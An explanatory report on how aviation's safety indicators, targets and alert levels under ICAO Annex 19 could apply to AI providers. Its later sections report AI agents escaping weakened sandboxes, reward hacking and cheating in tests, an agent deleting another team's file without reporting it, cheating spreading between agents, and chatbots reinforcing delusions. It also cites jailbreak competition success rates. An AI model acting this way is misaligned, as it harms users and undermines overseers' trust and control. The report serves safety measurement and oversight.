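# Setting safety performance targets and alert levels for AI systems

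## What indicators, targets and alert levels are

An organisation measures its safety performance by counting particular events, dividing the count by the amount of activity, and comparing the resulting rate with figures it set beforehand. Airlines, airports, air traffic services and their regulators have done this for years. They track the rates of events ranging from crashes to birds near a runway, and decide what values those rates should reach and at what values somebody must investigate a worsening rate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), an intergovernmental body set up under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, issues the common rules. Annex 19 to that convention covers safety management.

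AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or systems and make them available to others, also have to decide which harmful events to count, how many are too many, and when to act on a rise. Aviation's vocabulary is a useful place to start.

### The basic terms

A safety performance indicator ("indicator" for short) is a metric for measuring and monitoring safety. It is usually a count of events divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which those events could have happened. One indicator in aviation is the number of runway excursions per million movements. In a runway excursion, an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. The exposure is the number of movements (take-offs and landings). For an AI provider, exposure might be the number of conversations, or the number of tasks that an AI agent carries out.

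ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the guidance that accompanies Annex 19, includes a worked example with this indicator. An organisation records 100 excursions per million movements in 2018. This rate is its baseline, the value over a past period against which it compares later values. The organisation judges the rate too high and sets the objective of halving it by 2022.

A safety performance target, or target, is the value an indicator should reach by a stated date. The organisation in the example sets one for each year on the way to its objective: fewer than 78 excursions per million movements in 2019, fewer than 64 in 2020 and fewer than 55 in 2021. The yearly steps shrink because the organisation expects faster progress at the start.

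An alert level is a value of an indicator that, once crossed, starts an evaluation, a decision or a remedy. ICAO usually calls this a "trigger", though a chart in the same manual uses the label "alert levels". In the example, the organisation meets its 2019 target. In 2020 it misses the target, and the rate exceeds the alert level in two consecutive reporting periods. Decision makers can then see that performance has worsened and decide how to respond.

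The baseline has to come before the targets and alert levels. ICAO's *Safety Performance Management Methodologies Series Runway Excursion*, a later worked example on the same hazard, advises organisations to monitor for a period before setting their own target figures. Some of its indicators have no target because ICAO considers it more useful to watch their trend. It also measures excursions per 100,000 movements, so a baseline of 100 per million would appear there as 10. Anyone comparing two organisations has to check which unit each one uses.

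### Why a rate and not only a count

Suppose air traffic controllers record three altitude deviations (flights that stray from their assigned height) in July and six in August. A manager who sees only the count will worry. But if traffic also doubled, from 30,000 movements to 60,000, the rate is one deviation per 10,000 movements in both months.

This example comes from ICAO's manual, which makes a small error in saying that the rate decreased. If the count and traffic both double, the rate stays the same. It would have fallen only if traffic had more than doubled. The argument for using a rate still holds, because a raw count changes with traffic as well as with safety.

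The count can also fall while the rate rises, which is easier to miss. If a quiet month has two deviations in 10,000 movements, the count has fallen from July's three but the rate has doubled. Services whose use is growing fast, including many AI services, will mostly have the first problem, because their count of harmful events can rise every month while each conversation or task becomes safer.

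Counts are still useful because a rate can improve while the number of people harmed goes up, if the denominator grows faster. A count is also enough when the target is zero. For example, one of ICAO's indicative targets for runways is zero excursions linked to a surface deficiency that nobody reported or dealt with.

### Lagging, precursor and leading indicators

Indicators also differ in how close they are to the harm. Lagging indicators measure harm that has occurred, precursor indicators measure lesser events that can precede harm, and leading indicators measure the work people do to prevent harm. ICAO's manual illustrates all three with two chains of events.

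| Kind of indicator | Bird strikes | Runway excursions |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Bird strikes; birds drawn into engines | Excursions per 1,000 landings |
| Precursor | Radar detections of birds; sightings near aircraft | Unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings |
| Leading | Bird-scaring activity; grass mowing; crop control | Percentage of pilots trained in stabilised approach procedures |

An approach is unstabilised when the aircraft comes in to land outside set limits, for instance too fast or too high.

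The reason to look beyond lagging indicators is mostly statistical. Accidents are what people care about and are easy to count, but there may be only one in a year, or none, which is too few to show a trend. A year without accidents may reflect a safe system or good luck, and ICAO warns of false confidence in a system that may be "perilously close to an accident".

Precursors happen far more often than the events they precede, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. They can also show whether a particular safeguard works. In *How to understand SPIs and SPTs in simple language* (2023), Kuwait's aviation regulator explains that the number of unstabilised approaches bears on the chance of a runway excursion and is also a direct check on the airline's stabilised-approach policy.

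Leading indicators are available earliest, before anything has gone wrong, but they measure effort. An airport can double its bird-scaring patrols and still have more bird strikes, because the birds have got used to the noise or a neighbouring farmer has changed crops. ICAO therefore recommends using the different kinds of indicator together, and ideally choosing the lagging indicator first, so that each measure has a clear link to the harm it should help prevent. That link is an assumption about causes that needs testing. For example, radar detections of birds are worth tracking only if more detections go with more strikes.

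ICAO labels precursors inconsistently. The 2018 manual treats them as a type of lagging indicator because they are outcomes, only less severe ones. The later runway example lists the number of unstable approaches, a precursor, as a leading indicator. Treating precursors as a separate kind of indicator avoids this inconsistency.

### Safety management systems and the force of ICAO standards

In aviation, these numbers are part of a safety management system, which is an organisation's systematic approach to managing safety, including its structures, responsibilities, policies and procedures. Annex 19 divides the system into four components (policy, objectives and resources; risk management; assurance; promotion) and twelve elements. Measuring safety performance is one of the assurance elements. States must require such a system from service providers, including international airlines, air traffic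 services, certified aerodromes, aircraft manufacturers and many maintenance and training organisations. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extended this requirement, with effect from 26 November 2026, to certified heliports and certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international operations. States manage safety at the national level through a state safety programme, an integrated set of laws, regulations, policies and activities.

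Annex 19 contains Standards and Recommended Practices. A Standard uses the verb "shall" and is a specification that ICAO considers necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation. A Recommended Practice uses "should" and is one that ICAO considers desirable. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state must notify ICAO if its rules or practices differ from a Standard, even if its own rule is stricter. This duty does not cover Recommended Practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, but ICAO encourages states to report those differences too.

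In its letter to states on Amendment 2, ICAO describes Standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a state to the extent that the state has not notified a difference. ICAO also tells the public that each state has sovereign responsibility for interpreting and implementing its standards. Albisinni (2022), a legal scholar, describes the standards as highly effective for rules that are not formally binding. These descriptions are consistent because a state can depart from a Standard but has to notify ICAO, which passes the notice on to the other states. The arrangement depends on states filing their notices, and ICAO's Assembly and Council have repeatedly found the timeliness of notifications less than satisfactory.

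Indicators, targets and alert levels also differ in legal force. A Standard in Amendment 2, due to apply from 26 November 2026, requires states to establish indicators, with targets "where appropriate". This requirement replaces the earlier duty to set an acceptable level of safety performance. Alert levels have the least force, since Annex 19 does not require one for each indicator, as ICAO explains in its guidance on safety performance management.

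### What an alert level is not

An organisation tries to reach its target and hopes never to cross its alert level, but the two are easily confused because both are lines on the same chart. Suppose the organisation in the runway example, whose 2020 target was fewer than 64 excursions per million movements, had set its alert level at 90. A rate of 75 would miss the target without crossing the alert level, which would mean that the organisation was doing better than its baseline but improving more slowly than planned. At a rate of 95, it would cross the alert level, and someone would have to find out what had happened. An organisation that checks its rate against the alert level every month can also cross it in one bad month and still meet its target for the year.

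The two numbers are also usually set in different ways. Managers choose a target based on what they want and can achieve, whereas an alert level is commonly calculated from the indicator's past values and how much they vary. Both differ from risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm that an organisation or regulator has decided not to exceed. ICAO treats crossing an alert level as a sign that the activity has moved outside limits set in advance. This does not prove that anyone has failed, and decision makers may then take remedial action or decide that none is necessary.

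In AI, alert levels also get confused with capability thresholds, probably because crossing either one sets off action. Some AI developers have written safety policies that require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, which developers usually establish by testing it, while an alert level concerns how often something happens in use. A model can be well above a capability threshold and never have contributed to any harm, while a much weaker model gives thousands of people bad medical advice.

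Aviation's rules for private flying include something comparable to a capability threshold. Operators of large or turbojet aeroplanes on international general aviation flights must meet criteria for a safety management system because of the kind of aircraft they fly, regardless of their accident rate. An AI provider can likewise need both a capability threshold to determine which safeguards a model must have and alert levels to show whether harm is becoming more frequent once people are using the model.

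### Three questions for AI providers

An AI provider or an outside body could set the targets and alert levels. The provider knows its systems and has the data, but it also has a reason to set alert levels it will never cross. A regulator or industry body would have less reason to be lenient, but also less information unless the provider shared its data. In aviation, service providers measure their own safety performance and states monitor it. Under a Recommended Practice in Annex 19, states should also ensure that providers' measures take account of the national ones.

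According to ICAO, alert levels work best with ample data, and the idea originally suited purely technical systems such as aircraft engines. They are less reliable where people interact with the technology, as they constantly do with AI systems. A large AI provider has plenty of usage to measure, but its models and users change quickly, so last year's baseline may describe a product that no longer exists. The worst harms may also be too rare for the provider to calculate a rate.

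Under ICAO's definition, a breach can lead to anything from an evaluation to a remedy. For an AI provider, the response might be an internal review, new safeguards, a report to a regulator or, at the most severe, withdrawing a model. Somebody has to decide before a breach which of these steps are compulsory, how soon they must happen and who is responsible for them, because afterwards the people deciding will also be the ones who stand to lose by acting.

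## How aviation states and operators agree on safety levels

A state and its service providers agree on safety figures through a series of proposals and reviews. The state decides what it wants to improve and how to measure it. Each service provider chooses measures for its own operation, and the regulator judges whether they are good enough. Until 26 November 2026, every state also had to establish an acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) for its civil aviation as a whole. ICAO dropped that requirement after many states struggled to meet it.

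### From national objectives to a provider's own indicators

The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), whose members include the aviation authorities of the United States, Brazil, Japan and Australia, set out the procedure in detail in *Guidance for Comprehensive Safety Performance Management in a State Safety Programme* (2019). The guidance was meant to help states establish an ALoSP, but most of its steps make sense without one.

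A state starts with a "risk picture", an understanding of where the most serious risks in its aviation system are. These risks differ from country to country. For example, northern and mountainous countries have more trouble with ice on aircraft, while others have many sightseeing flights by balloon or helicopter. These examples come from *Acceptable Level of Safety Performance (AloSP)* (2021), guidance published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and written by experts from several member states.

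From the risk picture the state derives its safety objectives, which are short statements of the outcomes it wants. It then attaches indicators and targets to each objective. SM ICG illustrates this with a fictitious state:

| Objective | Indicator | Current value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut incidents in commercial aviation by 15% by 2018 | Take-offs using erroneous parameters, such as a wrong weight | 150 a year | 100 a year |
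| | Fires in flight | 10 a year | 25% fewer over the next year |
| Improve the industry's safety culture | Assessments of providers' safety culture | 60% of providers | All providers, with progress since the first assessment |
| | Average result of safety management system evaluations | 60% | 70% |
| Comply better with ICAO's standards | Effective implementation, ICAO's measure of a state's capacity for safety oversight | 65% | 85% |

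The first two indicators count events, and the others measure how well the regulator and the industry do their safety work. SM ICG wants states to track both kinds to see whether better safety work coincides with fewer incidents. The two event targets are counts rather than rates, so they would become harder to meet if traffic grew.

SM ICG recommends that a working group gather the data and propose a target level, and that a board of senior managers decide. The board needs people who control budgets, because meeting the targets requires funding for improvements. SM ICG also wants the industry involved at this stage.

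Service providers then choose their own objectives, indicators and targets. EASA expects them to take account of the national objectives and to cover risks specific to their own operations. Providers should also have a say in the national indicators, and the state should consider whether an indicator that one provider uses would suit the whole sector.

EASA recommends regular workshops for this, and cites the Luton Safety Stack, a joint initiative on ground handling. In the first year of harmonised procedures, incidents of ground-handling damage fell by 100% while traffic rose by 5%. But EASA does not give the number of incidents in the year before, and if there were only two, the fall could easily be luck.

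The regulator checks that the provider has considered the national objectives, set its own, dealt with its specific risks, and chosen measures that fit with the state's. EASA suggests that regulators do this when they assess the provider's management system. If the provider later misses a target, EASA takes this as a sign that the safety measures are not working or that the indicator was a poor choice, rather than as a breach of the rules. The regulator should then ask what the provider is doing about it.

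Agreement can be looser in practice. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, asked its member states how they handled safety performance. States with many service providers said the providers mostly set their targets alone. About half of the states that responded required providers to report on agreed indicators every three to twelve months. In many countries, then, the provider chose the figures before the regulator reviewed them, and some regulators may not have seen them.

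### How a package of indicators became one score

ICAO defined the acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) as the minimum level of safety performance of civil aviation in a state, expressed in targets and indicators. The definition leaves open how a state should derive one level from a dozen indicators. ICAO's training module *Acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP)* (2015) offered a method.

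Every indicator in the module has an alert level, calculated from the previous year's average and standard deviation, and a target, which is a percentage improvement on that average. At the end of the year the state checks whether each indicator breached its alert level and whether it met its target. Three of the module's examples, for the year 2010, look like this:

| Indicator | Alert level breached? | Target | Target met? |
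|---|---|---|---|
| Air operators' accidents and serious incidents per 1,000 flight hours | Yes | 5% better than 2009 | No |
| Ground accidents and serious incidents at aerodromes per 10,000 ground movements | Yes | 3% better than 2009 | Yes |
| Serious incidents in air traffic services per 100,000 air movements | No | 4% better than 2009 | No |

The state then combines the answers into a percentage. Suppose it gave one point for each alert level not breached and one for each target met. These three indicators would earn two of six possible points, or 33%.

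The package in ICAO's example scores 57.8%. At the start of the next period, the state sets the minimum score it wants, taking the last one into account. The module gives 60% as a possible new acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP) for the country's whole aviation system, which is 2.2 percentage points above the last score.

### What a score of 60% would mean

A score of this kind has some use because it measures how far the state and its service providers kept within the limits and reached the goals they had set. If it fell from 58% to 40%, senior managers would have good reason to ask why. Calculating it also requires someone to look at every indicator at least once a year.

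Very different years can produce the same score, and the score does not estimate how likely an accident is. Take the three indicators above, with one point per favourable answer. In one year, air operators breach their alert level and miss their target, while aerodromes and air traffic services stay within their alert levels and meet their targets. The score is four out of six, or 67%. In another year, no sector's accident or incident rate rises enough to set off an alert, but only one sector meets its target, so the score is again 67%.

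The state could weight air operators' accidents more heavily than minor collisions on the apron. The result would then depend on the weights, and someone would have to justify them.

The score also depends on how demanding the targets are. A state could raise its score from 57.8% to 60% by targeting improvements of 1% instead of 5%. Even with the same percentages, the targets become easier after a bad year, because the method resets them annually. In ICAO's sample data, incidents averaged 0.16 per 1,000 flight hours, so a 5% improvement meant a target of 0.15. If the rate rose to 0.20, the next target would be 0.19. The state could meet that target and earn the point with a rate well above the original 0.16.

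EASA raised several of these objections in its guidance, asking whether an aggregate level would remain acceptable "while a major risk looms in one sector" and what would happen to the weighting factors. Its experts concluded that states should judge targets individually, because a state can identify which problem to work on from a missed target but not from a low overall score. A regulator that summed up an AI provider's safety in one figure would have the same problem.

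### How European states fared

European states had a real target to meet, with a date attached. Under ICAO's Global Aviation Safety Plan, states with an effective implementation score above 60% were to have a state safety programme in place by 2017, and an ALoSP was a required part of that programme. EUROCONTROL checked progress in the winter before the deadline by surveying its 41 member states and searching published documents. It found enough information on 35 of them:

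| Progress with the state safety programme | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Had started to analyse the gaps between their practice and ICAO's requirements | 7 |
| Had reviewed every question in that analysis | 11 |
| Had an action plan for everything still missing | 16 |
| Had completed all actions | 1 |

Seven of the 35 states had an ALoSP in place, 14 had part of one and 14 had none. EUROCONTROL concluded that many states would miss the deadline.

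The states had rated themselves more favourably, with 11 of the 26 that completed the survey (42%) reporting a fully established ALoSP. After checking these answers against other information, EUROCONTROL accepted only seven of all 35 states as having one, so at least four had claimed more than the reviewers could confirm. The final classification also depended on the reviewers' judgement, because they worked from documents and did not inspect the states.

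Setting targets was the most common difficulty, reported by 83% of the states interviewed. Choosing indicators was difficult for 79%, and 46% had too little historical data to base a target on. Some states had no indicators, and one had 75. Only half of the states that responded had an established way of monitoring their indicators against the targets.

Three of the ten states with more than 50 service providers had a full ALoSP, but none of the 11 states with ten providers or fewer did. EUROCONTROL had assumed that states with large aviation systems would find the task hardest, because they have more providers to cover. The report does not establish why the results differed. One plausible reason is that small states have fewer events to learn from, and EUROCONTROL noted that help with defining indicators without historical data would matter most to them.

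These findings show that ALoSP was hard to put into practice, but they don't show that the idea was wrong. EUROCONTROL itself wanted European states to agree on a common approach, with clearer guidance and shared examples.

### What ICAO changed

ICAO took a different course. Its Thirteenth Air Navigation Conference had recommended a review of the concept. Many members of ICAO's Safety Management Panel, the expert group that develops Annex 19, also asked for a rethink, according to *Guidance for Comprehensive Safety Performance Management in an SSP*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary. They thought it better for a state to work towards its safety objectives than to assess whether its level of performance was acceptable.

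ICAO gave similar reasons when it sent Amendment 2 to the states. It wanted to address their difficulties in establishing an ALoSP and to apply the lessons learned. Eighty-three states and eight international organisations replied to the consultation on the amendment, and ICAO's Council adopted it on 23 June 2025. It became effective on 4 November 2025, about a year before states had to apply it.

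The central change is to Standard 3.4.2.1. The old text obliged states to establish the ALoSP "to be achieved" through their state safety programme. The new text obliges them to establish indicators, "supported by qualitative means as needed", and targets "where appropriate". States must use these to measure the performance of their civil aviation system and their progress towards its safety objectives. Several neighbouring provisions changed as well:

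| Subject | Before Amendment 2 | Since 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An overall acceptable level | Required | No longer mentioned |
| National indicators | Named in a note, as a way to show the ALoSP | Required |
| National targets | Named in the same note | Required "where appropriate" |
| National safety objectives | Recommended | Required |
| Monitoring each provider's safety performance | Recommended, as a periodic review | Required |
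| Evaluating whether safety actions work | Recommended | Required |
| State's acceptance of providers' indicators and targets | Recommended | Removed |
| Providers' measurement taking account of the state's | No specific provision | Recommended |

A state can now comply without declaring any safety level acceptable or setting a target for every indicator. But it must have national objectives, which it could previously treat as optional, and measure its progress towards them.

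The conditional wording on targets seems to be a compromise. In 2021 EASA quoted a possible new text that required indicators but did not mention targets. The Council adopted a version that restored targets, but only where appropriate, and added qualitative means. EASA had already observed that some national objectives are not fully measurable. For example, a state that wants a better safety culture may learn more from interviews and expert assessments than from a percentage.

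ICAO estimated in its impact assessment that states and the industry would need two to five years to develop the skills for the new provisions on safety performance, but these became applicable 17 months after they were adopted.

### Judging a provider's indicators under the new rules

Before the amendment, Recommendation 3.3.2.2 advised states to ensure that service providers' indicators and targets were acceptable to the state. ICAO removed it without saying so in the covering letter, but the removal is clear from the renumbering. The old 3.3.2.3 is now 3.3.2.2, and the provision after it has also moved up one number.

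Under a new recommendation, 3.4.2.2, states should ensure that providers' means of measuring safety performance "consider" the state's own measurement, where appropriate. The old wording invited the regulator to judge the provider's numbers, including whether a target was ambitious enough. Under the new wording, an airline could fully consider the national indicators and still set itself an easy target.

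The regulator can still object to how a provider measures safety. Under several Standards in Annex 19, a provider's safety management system must be acceptable to the responsible state and must include a way to measure safety performance. If an airline proposed to count only its training hours, the regulator could find that measure inadequate and refuse to accept the system. It would have a harder time rejecting a sensible indicator just because the target was modest.

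The regulator's duty to monitor each provider's performance, now a Standard, also allows it to respond when results worsen, whether or not it approved the target in advance. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation for states in the Middle East, lists this duty among the provisions that ICAO upgraded from recommendations. However, the regulator then acts only after the provider has worked to a lax target for some time.

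The amendment does not prevent a state from keeping formal approval of indicators in its national rules. The practical effect of removing the old recommendation will depend on how many states had followed it.

### The case for an overall level

Annex 19 still defines safety as the state in which the risks of aviation are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". Someone therefore has to decide what level is acceptable, even though no Standard now requires a state to record that level as an acceptable level of safety performance (ALoSP).

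SM ICG advised against judging a state's safety by a simple pass or fail on its targets. A state may meet all its targets because it set them too low, or while its performance is getting steadily worse within the permitted limits. Missing a few targets also does not necessarily mean that safety is unacceptable. SM ICG recommended that senior managers look at the indicators' results and trends together, check the overall rate of accidents and serious incidents, and ask whether the state is working on the right problems.

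A state that judges itself one objective at a time can make good progress on runway excursions and bird strikes while a risk for which it has no objective keeps growing. An overall review gives managers a chance to notice that risk and to move money and staff between sectors. The public can also learn from it whether flying in the country is safe enough, which is what most people would ask.

EASA replied that acceptability changes with time and with what society expects, so it cannot be the final goal. A state that has reached its acceptable level might also conclude that it can stop improving. Both points count against treating the level as an endpoint, but they are less persuasive against a yearly review in which senior managers judge the whole system and give their reasons. The new Standard allows such a review, since it still refers to the performance of the state's civil aviation system,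 but states can do without the percentage.

### The manual that should explain the new text

States' use of targets depends largely on how they read "where appropriate" in the new Standard. A note to the Standard refers them to the *Safety Management Manual* for guidance on when to use targets, and ICAO had planned a fifth edition of the manual for the end of 2025.

In *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)*, Belshaw (2026) described the panel's October 2025 meeting, which he attended for the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. ICAO had postponed the manual to the first half of 2026 because the final review of Amendment 2 was delayed and resources were short. It still aimed to have the manual ready before the new Standard applied.

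In early November 2026, ICAO's safety management website described only the fourth edition. This is only weak evidence that the fifth had not appeared, because the news on that page was about a year old. The fourth edition still explains how to establish an ALoSP.

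## Choosing what to count, and how the count can be distorted

ICAO has dropped the acceptable level of safety performance, but its advice on choosing indicators does not depend on that concept, and most of it suits AI. According to ICAO, an indicator should relate to a safety objective, use available data and reliable measurement, be specific and quantifiable, and be realistic for the organisation producing it.

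### ICAO's tests applied to AI

Many plausible AI indicators fail at least one of these tests. Suppose a provider's objective is for its chatbot not to make things worse for people who are thinking of suicide. The number of suicides in which the chatbot played a part relates directly to this objective, but the provider has no reliable data on it, because it hears of deaths only from families, journalists or courts, if at all. The provider can easily count the requests its chatbot refuses, but that count shows little about whether anyone got help. "Harmful responses" is not specific until someone writes down which responses qualify. Having a psychiatrist read every relevant conversation would solve much of this, but no large provider could find enough psychiatrists.

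The provider will probably settle on a precursor, such as the share of these conversations in which the model describes a method of suicide. In *Measuring Safety Performance* (2013), SM ICG warned organisations not to call an event a precursor unless they can demonstrate that it correlates with the more serious one. This is hard for an AI provider, which seldom knows what a user did after closing the app. It can at least write down the link it assumes and look for evidence against it. If it investigates twenty serious incidents and the model described a method in none of them, it is probably counting the wrong thing.

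ICAO also lists six things that the written definition of an indicator should contain. This is how they might look for an AI agent that writes software:

| ICAO's item | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| What the indicator measures | Tasks in which the agent deletes or overwrites files outside the user's request |
| Its purpose and audience | To show the head of agent safety whether limits on the agent's permissions work |
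| Units and calculation | Affected tasks per 100,000 tasks in which the agent could change files; each task counts once, however many files it affects |
| Who collects, validates, monitors, reports and acts | The monitoring team collects, monitors and reports; a separate audit team validates; the head of agent safety acts |
| Where or how to collect the data | An automated detector that reads all agent logs, with user reports as a second source |
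| How often | Daily collection, monthly monitoring and reporting, quarterly analysis |

The row on calculation needs the most discussion, because without the rule that each task counts once, a single bad run that deleted 4,000 files could outweigh a year of ordinary errors. AI providers should also add a seventh item, the versions of the model and the detector, because either can change several times a year.

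### Users, tasks, hours or tokens

Suppose the provider of this coding agent records 120 harmful deletions in January and 240 in June. Over the same period, its users grow from 100,000 to 150,000 and their tasks from 1 million to 2 million a month. The agent also takes on longer jobs, so the average task increases from 15 to 30 minutes and from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

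| Measure | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful deletions | 120 | 240 | Doubled |
| Per 100,000 users | 120 | 160 | Up by a third |
| Per 100,000 tasks | 12 | 12 | None |
| Per 100,000 hours of autonomous work | 48 | 24 | Halved |
| Per billion tokens | 2.4 | 0.6 | Down by three-quarters |

All five rows are correct, so a press office could publish whichever it preferred. The rate per user comes closest to showing a customer how likely the agent is to wreck something of theirs this month. The rate per task shows the risk of handing over one more job. The rate per hour matters for agents that run unattended for a long time, but it depends on speed, since a model that does the same work in half the time will have twice the rate per hour.

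Tokens are the weakest choice of denominator. A model that reasons longer before acting uses more tokens, so its rate of file deletions per token falls even if it deletes just as many files.

For most agents, tasks are the best main denominator, with hours as a second one where tasks vary a lot in length. The provider should leave out tasks in which the event could not have happened. If it launched a popular research mode in which the agent can only read files, including those tasks would lower the rate and make the agent look safer. It should also choose the denominator before seeing the results, and publish the count and the exposure so that others can calculate rates with other denominators.

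For chatbots, the usual choice is between counting users, conversations and messages. Longer conversations give the model more chances to go wrong, so a shift towards them can raise the rate per conversation while the rate per message stays the same.

Rates per user have a similar problem, because they can rise when each person sends more messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often over time. Suppose one message in 10,000 were concerning, and such messages occurred at random. Someone who sent 20 messages a week would have about a 0.2% chance of appearing in that week's figures, and someone who sent 40 about 0.4%. In reality such messages cluster in a few people's conversations, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

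The choice of denominator can change a success rate greatly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes figures from competitions in which people try to get past AI models' safeguards. Of 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The second figure is more useful to someone worried about a determined attacker.

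### OpenAI's figures on people in distress

The best-known published rates from actual use of an AI system appeared in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many of its users and messages showed possible signs of a crisis:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
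| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing messages by users therefore doesn't give the number of such messages a typical user in crisis sends. The categories also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

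These shares describe the users more than the product. About 1,500 in every million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but ChatGPT may have helped some of them, harmed others and made no difference to the rest. If the share rose, the chatbot could be making people's distress worse, more people in distress could be turning to it, or OpenAI could have become better at spotting them. The share alone is therefore nearly useless as a safety indicator. A better indicator is the number of bad responses to these users divided by the number of such users.

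OpenAI measured its models' responses in three ways. It estimated how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in real use, scored the model before and after the update on difficult test conversations, and asked clinicians to compare the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cut in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
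| Compliant responses in difficult tests, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
| Cut in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first row gives the percentage reductions but not the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and anyone setting a target would need to know which.

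The second row gives actual levels, but only for hard cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing cases this way also tends to make the next model look better than it is, because if a test contains mostly the old model's failures, a new model that fails equally often but on different cases will seem to have improved.

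That may partly explain why undesired responses in the psychosis and mania category fell by 89% in the test (from 73% to 8%) but by only 65% in real use. Undesired responses on suicide and self-harm, however, fell by about 61% in the test, slightly less than in real use. The difference between test results and real use varies by category, so OpenAI could not correct for it by reducing every test result by a fixed proportion.

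Two clinicians judging the same response agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a change of a few percentage points in the rate of bad responses between two panels may reflect who was on them.

OpenAI appears not to have updated its shares of users in crisis since, and it warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable. The most useful later evidence comes from Transluce, an independent evaluator, which in August 2026 published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models. These results broadly support OpenAI's account of improvement, though Transluce made many of its simulated users deliberately difficult.

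### How often agents break the rules in tests

Most published rates for AI agents come from tests. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its models will reach outside a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. It deliberately weakens the sandbox, runs each model through 1,000 scenarios, and counts how many times the model uses files from outside the sandbox. An old model does so in 40% of scenarios, and two newer ones do so in 3.2% and 3.0%.

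The drop from 40% is far too large to be chance. The difference between 3.2% and 3.0% is only two scenarios and probably means nothing. The developer weakened the sandbox, so the rates measure what the models do when they have an easy way out of it, which should be rarer in ordinary use.

Gray Swan measures a broader kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this case and the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

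Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An average over so few scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could deal with the first model by keeping it away from one type of task, but it would have to monitor the second all the time. Anyone using such a rate as an indicator should therefore ask for the results by scenario.

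The UK government's AI Security Institute has also measured cheating in tests of hacking ability. It counts any action outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Chance could easily produce that difference, which amounts to six runs.

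These rates come from newer models than Gray Swan's, but the tasks and the definition of cheating also differ. The two sets of rates therefore don't show that cheating by OpenAI's models fell from about 12% of runs to under 1%.

### From tests to use

The rate of misbehavior measured in a test depends heavily on the test's conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, varying what the agents could see of their teammates' work. When the record of earlier submissions was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

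The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour.

A provider that measured a low cheating rate when testing its agent alone could therefore see a much higher rate when customers ran the agent in teams. The cheating might also come in bursts, with many days of little or no cheating and then a day when a whole team copied one shortcut. Counting each copied cheat separately would overstate the number of independent failures, so the provider should record how many teams were involved as well as how many agents.

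Tests are still better than real use for comparing models. Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, which is impossible with real people. In real use, a new model may look worse because it attracted more vulnerable customers. A sensible provider will track both rates but chart them separately, using tests to decide whether a model is ready and rates from real use to find out whether people are being harmed.

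A provider can also check how well its test results agree with results from real use. If its tests rank three models in one order and a year of real use ranks them in another, the tests need improving. Transluce used anonymised information about real conversations with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to make its simulated users more realistic. It also studied how models in the consumer apps differ from the versions that developers use.

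### Under-reporting and over-reporting

A provider's count can change for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. ICAO calls one of these reasons reporting bias. Staff may report too little after a change in working practices, until they have accepted it, and too much after a change in the legal protection of reports. AI providers will see the same bias in user reports. For example, moving the "report" button to the top of the screen could suddenly double the number of reports.

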